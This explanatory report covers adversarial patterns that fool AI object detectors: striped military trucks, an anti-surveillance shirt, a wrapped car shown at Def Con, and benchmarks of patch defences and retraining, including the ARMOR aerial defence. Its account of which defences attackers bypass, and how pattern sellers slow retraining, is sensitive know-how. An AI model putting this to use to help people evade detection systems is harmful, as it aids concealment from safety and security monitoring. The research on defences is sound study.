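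Experts who spoke to RFE/RL also thought the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that a design would affect a detector that had not been trained on it. This works differently from a computed patch. The painter only has to make the truck look unlike the trucks in the training pictures, which requires no access to the detector or a surrogate. Nobody has shown that the Russian designs came from a computer model.

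A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian programme for military technology, said that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but he wouldn't discuss specifics. He also said that a human authorizes every strike, and a human can easily recognize a truck despite the stripes. The stripes could still help a truck go unnoticed. The Hornet, one of the drones involved, reportedly lets an operator choose a target that AI may have flagged, so one person could supervise several drones and may never notice a truck that the software doesn't flag. But if the operator does notice it, the stripes help to distinguish it from the civilian trucks on the same roads.

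The American decoys have a clearer purpose because their manufacturer built them to deceive air defences. Newdick and Rogoway reported in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (2026) that wreckage is the clearest evidence yet that US forces are using them over Iran. The decoys show that a well-funded military still pays for deception that requires no knowledge of a neural network's parameters, although they have nothing to do with camera detectors.

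### A shirt and a car

The known users of computed patterns outside laboratories are mainly artists, security researchers and people who object to surveillance. Two of their projects received wide attention in 2026.

The German artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front of Weckert's own camera, which was running a version of YOLO. The box labelled "person" disappeared whenever Koebler held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. The pattern therefore works on a public model at close range, but Weckert hasn't tested it on the police cameras and doesn't know what software they use. Koebler gives no success rate, and holding the shirt flat avoids the creases and turns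 that weakened earlier clothing. Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* (2026) adds that the fabric makes its wearer very easy for people to spot.

Bill Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media wrapped the car, a Toyota Yaris, and Swearingen presented it at the Def Con security conference on 7 August 2026. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he said the test had proved the pattern effective.

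Later details make the result much less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident about the unwrapped car and, according to Swearingen, saves a picture only when its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops mentions no test with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, so the covered windows may explain some of the effect. Flock could also respond by lowering the 75% threshold, which requires no retraining, though it would then save more pictures of things that aren't cars.

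The demonstration also involved only one car and one camera. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* noted in August that nobody had published raw logs or an independent audit. Swearingen has run far more tests, about 31 million, but they are digital. He has beaten each of 11 open-source models, but no single pattern beats all of them. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he calls beating one model a solved problem and says he is now looking for a pattern that works on many, which someone walking past cameras of unknown make would need.

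Neither project was intended to do harm, and there is no publicly documented case of anyone using a computed pattern to hide an object from a detector for a harmful purpose. Apruzzese and colleagues also found no adversarial examples when they searched an incident database. This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most crimes, because a successful hiding attack may leave nothing to report. Still, if criminals used the method often, it would probably have failed in public at least once.

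### Noticing, retraining and redeploying

Zhang and colleagues describe the defender's response as a cycle, adapted from a military model of decision-making. First the defender notices that something is fooling the AI. Engineers then spend days to weeks developing a remedy, such as a retrained model. Finally the defender deploys it, which takes hours for a software update and weeks if people need new training. The first step is the only one whose length the researchers can't estimate, because the system gives no alert when it misses an object.

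Decoys are easier to notice, because each one produces a false detection that the defender can examine and use as a training example. A simple calculation shows how much the first step can matter. Suppose a hidden vehicle passes the sensors $r$ times a day and staff check a share $s$ of the pictures in which the software found nothing. If developing a remedy takes $D$ days and deploying it takes $U$, the pattern works for an average of

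$$T=\frac{1}{s\,r}+D+U$$

days. With five passes a day, checks on 1% of pictures, ten days of development and half a day to deploy, this comes to 30.5 days, of which 20 go by before anyone notices. Checking 2% of the pictures would save ten days, as much as making the development instant.

This assumes the pattern never fails. If it fails on one pass in ten, the software flags the vehicle about once every two days. In RAND's scenario, people review everything the software flags, so they would see the strange pattern within about two days instead of 20.

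The remedy may be easy or hard to develop. Zhang and colleagues consider it "often trivial" to protect a model against a known example, and in their simulation retraining undid nearly all the damage from radar reflectors. Discussing the striped trucks, Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that a classifier would need thousands of images of vehicles with the new paint. These views conflict less if the defender can make those images artificially. Engineers who have a clear picture of a flat pattern can paste it onto existing photographs, much as attackers do, but paint that follows the shape of a whole truck is harder to imitate.

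### How well known defences hold

Defenders can also prepare before an attack. In a 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 pictures with patches. Most of the defences look for the patch and remove or smooth it before the detector analyses the picture. The table shows, for six of the defences, how well detectors then found people in digital hiding attacks. "Worst case" is the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector.

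| Defence | Average precision, mean | Worst case | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | not given | none |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 0.07 seconds |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | about 30 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 0.46 seconds |
| LGS | 72% | 30% | 0.83 seconds |
| SAC | 61% | 21% | 0.04 seconds |
| DIFFender | 56% | 12% | 12 seconds |

The best defences more than doubled the average score, but processing time is a serious obstacle. Video at 30 frames a second leaves 0.033 seconds to check each frame. On the team's hardware, even SAC was too slow to check every frame, and PAD could check only two pictures a minute.

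Defences can also make a detector less accurate. YOLOv7 resisted the attacks fairly well without a defence, with an average precision of 65%. Adding DIFFender lowered this to 57%, and adding NutNet lowered it to 64%, presumably because they removed parts of the picture that the detector needed.

In the physical test, the team printed 30 patches and took 540 pictures with a phone at three, six and nine metres, under five levels of light and at angles up to 90 degrees to either side. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision rose from 60% at three metres to 85% at nine. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where most of its pattern is visible. Their scores there were 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. With only 18 pictures per patch, the test can show general trends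 but provides little evidence about any one pattern.

Defences that did well on stored pictures mostly did well on these too. The main exception was PAD, which found the patches but often mistook people for patches and blanked them out, hiding them from the vision system as the attacker intended.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence, so the attacker could compute a pattern aimed at both the defence and the detector. SAC was easy to bypass. PAD held up well, and DIFFender held up better than NutNet. PAD relies on a large, complex model that makes such a pattern hard to compute, while DIFFender includes random steps that make its response unpredictable. Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, look for properties that a patch needs to work, so a patch without those properties is less effective. That seems a sounder basis for a defence than making the attacker's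 calculation difficult, because better methods may overcome that difficulty, as happened with the stop signs of 2017.

No defence in the benchmark was all three of fast, accurate and hard to bypass. Two *certified* defences are mathematically proven to withstand certain patches, but only if the number and size of the patches stay within assumed limits. In the comparison with one patch per picture, they scored 69% to 71%, while NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard scored 85% to 87%.

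Most defences barely improved average precision against patches that look like natural pictures, and Zheng and colleagues describe these patches as better at evading defences. But the patches were also much worse at hiding people, so defences had less lost precision to recover. With no defence, average precision was 71% to 73% against the two natural-looking types, compared with 34% to 44% against three ordinary ones.

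The retraining results are the most useful for judging whether a pattern works only once. The team retrained three patch-finding defences on its new collection, then tested them on five types of patch from that collection and two that the team had held back, the adversarial cloak and T-shirt designs from 2019.

| Defence | Five known types, after retraining | Cloak, before and after | T-shirt, before and after |
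|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71% to 77% | 4% → 71% | 34% → 64% |
| Adyolo | 71% to 79% | 18% → 22% | 8% → 38% |
| NAPGuard | 85% to 86% | 52% → 73% | 50% → 71% |

Retraining on some patterns therefore helped against others, though unevenly. A detector may already resist an attacker's new design, but Adyolo's 22% against the cloak shows that defenders can't rely on this.

### A defence for aerial cameras

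Retraining usually requires labelled pictures, which are scarce for a newly installed aerial camera. *ARMOR*, published in August 2026, describes a defence of the same name for this situation. The team at Georgia Tech and two institutions in Abu Dhabi had 780 training pictures from the side street where Du and colleagues had tested their roof patches. During training, they blacked out everything outside the boxes around cars and put patches of random colours on the cars, so that the model learned to rely on the vehicle and ignore the patch. They added the original pictures back in a final stage because a model trained only on blacked-out ones drew many false boxes.

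The table compares the result with that of a YOLOv3 model that had ordinary training on the same street. The numbers are average confidence scores for real cars, and the usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.50.

| Test | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch computed on the original public model | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch computed on the defended model | 0.14 | 0.62 |
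| Printed patch on a car roof | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

On clear pictures, the defence lowers confidence by only 0.04, and the model misses no more cars than it does without the defence. On motion-blurred pictures, average confidence on unpatched toy cars falls by 0.30. The scores vary widely around 0.65, so the defended model probably missed some of these cars. A defender who watches fast traffic would have this weaker detection every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

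Attackers who know the defence can recover part of the attack's effect. When the team tried other ways of computing the patch, the most successful lowered confidence with ARMOR to 0.48, just under the threshold. With other defences, including PAD, confidence had already fallen to between 0.14 and 0.30 under the original attack. PAD did poorly here after doing well in the benchmark, which suggests that a defence tested on pedestrians may not work on cars seen from above.

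Lowering the detection threshold may also be an easier remedy. The patch computed against the ordinarily trained model reduced its confidence to 0.14, but the model's average precision stayed at 0.95 because the cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture. A lower threshold would have recovered most of them with few false alarms, at least on this street. It might let in many more in a busier or less familiar scene.

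### For whom a pattern works only once

Zhang and colleagues' claim that an attack works only once applies better to a military with analysts than to most other defenders. Such a military can make spot checks, compare sensors and update its software within hours of having a remedy. The claim is also strongest for the huge patches RAND had in mind, because repainting an area the size of a football field every few days is impractical. It is weaker for trucks, which soldiers can repaint overnight, and the second Russian design appeared soon after the first. A single use may also be enough if the pattern hides a missile launcher until it fires, since retraining the model the next week doesn't undo the loss.

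A carmaker that collects reports from its fleet could notice when some cars miss a stop sign that others detected the week before, since many cars pass the same sign and drivers can see when their car misses it. But the company has to check that a retrained model still works on every other kind of road before releasing it, and cars that don't receive updates remain vulnerable. An attacker who wants to cause a single crash may also not need the pattern to work for long.

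A pattern would probably stay useful longest against a shop camera. If it occasionally fails, the wearer is detected as one of thousands of ordinary customers. Nobody reviews those detections, so the failure doesn't reveal the pattern as it would in RAND's scenario. The owner may learn of a theft only when counting stock, and then has no reason to suspect the detector. The owner also depends on the supplier for a fix. According to Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, camera companies are likely to retrain on known patterns, but updating millions of installed cameras is complicated and expensive.

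Sellers of adversarial clothing already plan for retraining. Weckert intends to release a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train on them, and each garment in his limited edition has its own design. This slows defenders down, but the benchmark suggests that training on many published patterns gives some protection against private ones. A software supplier could also train its system to detect such patterns and raise an alarm, which would draw attention to the wearer.
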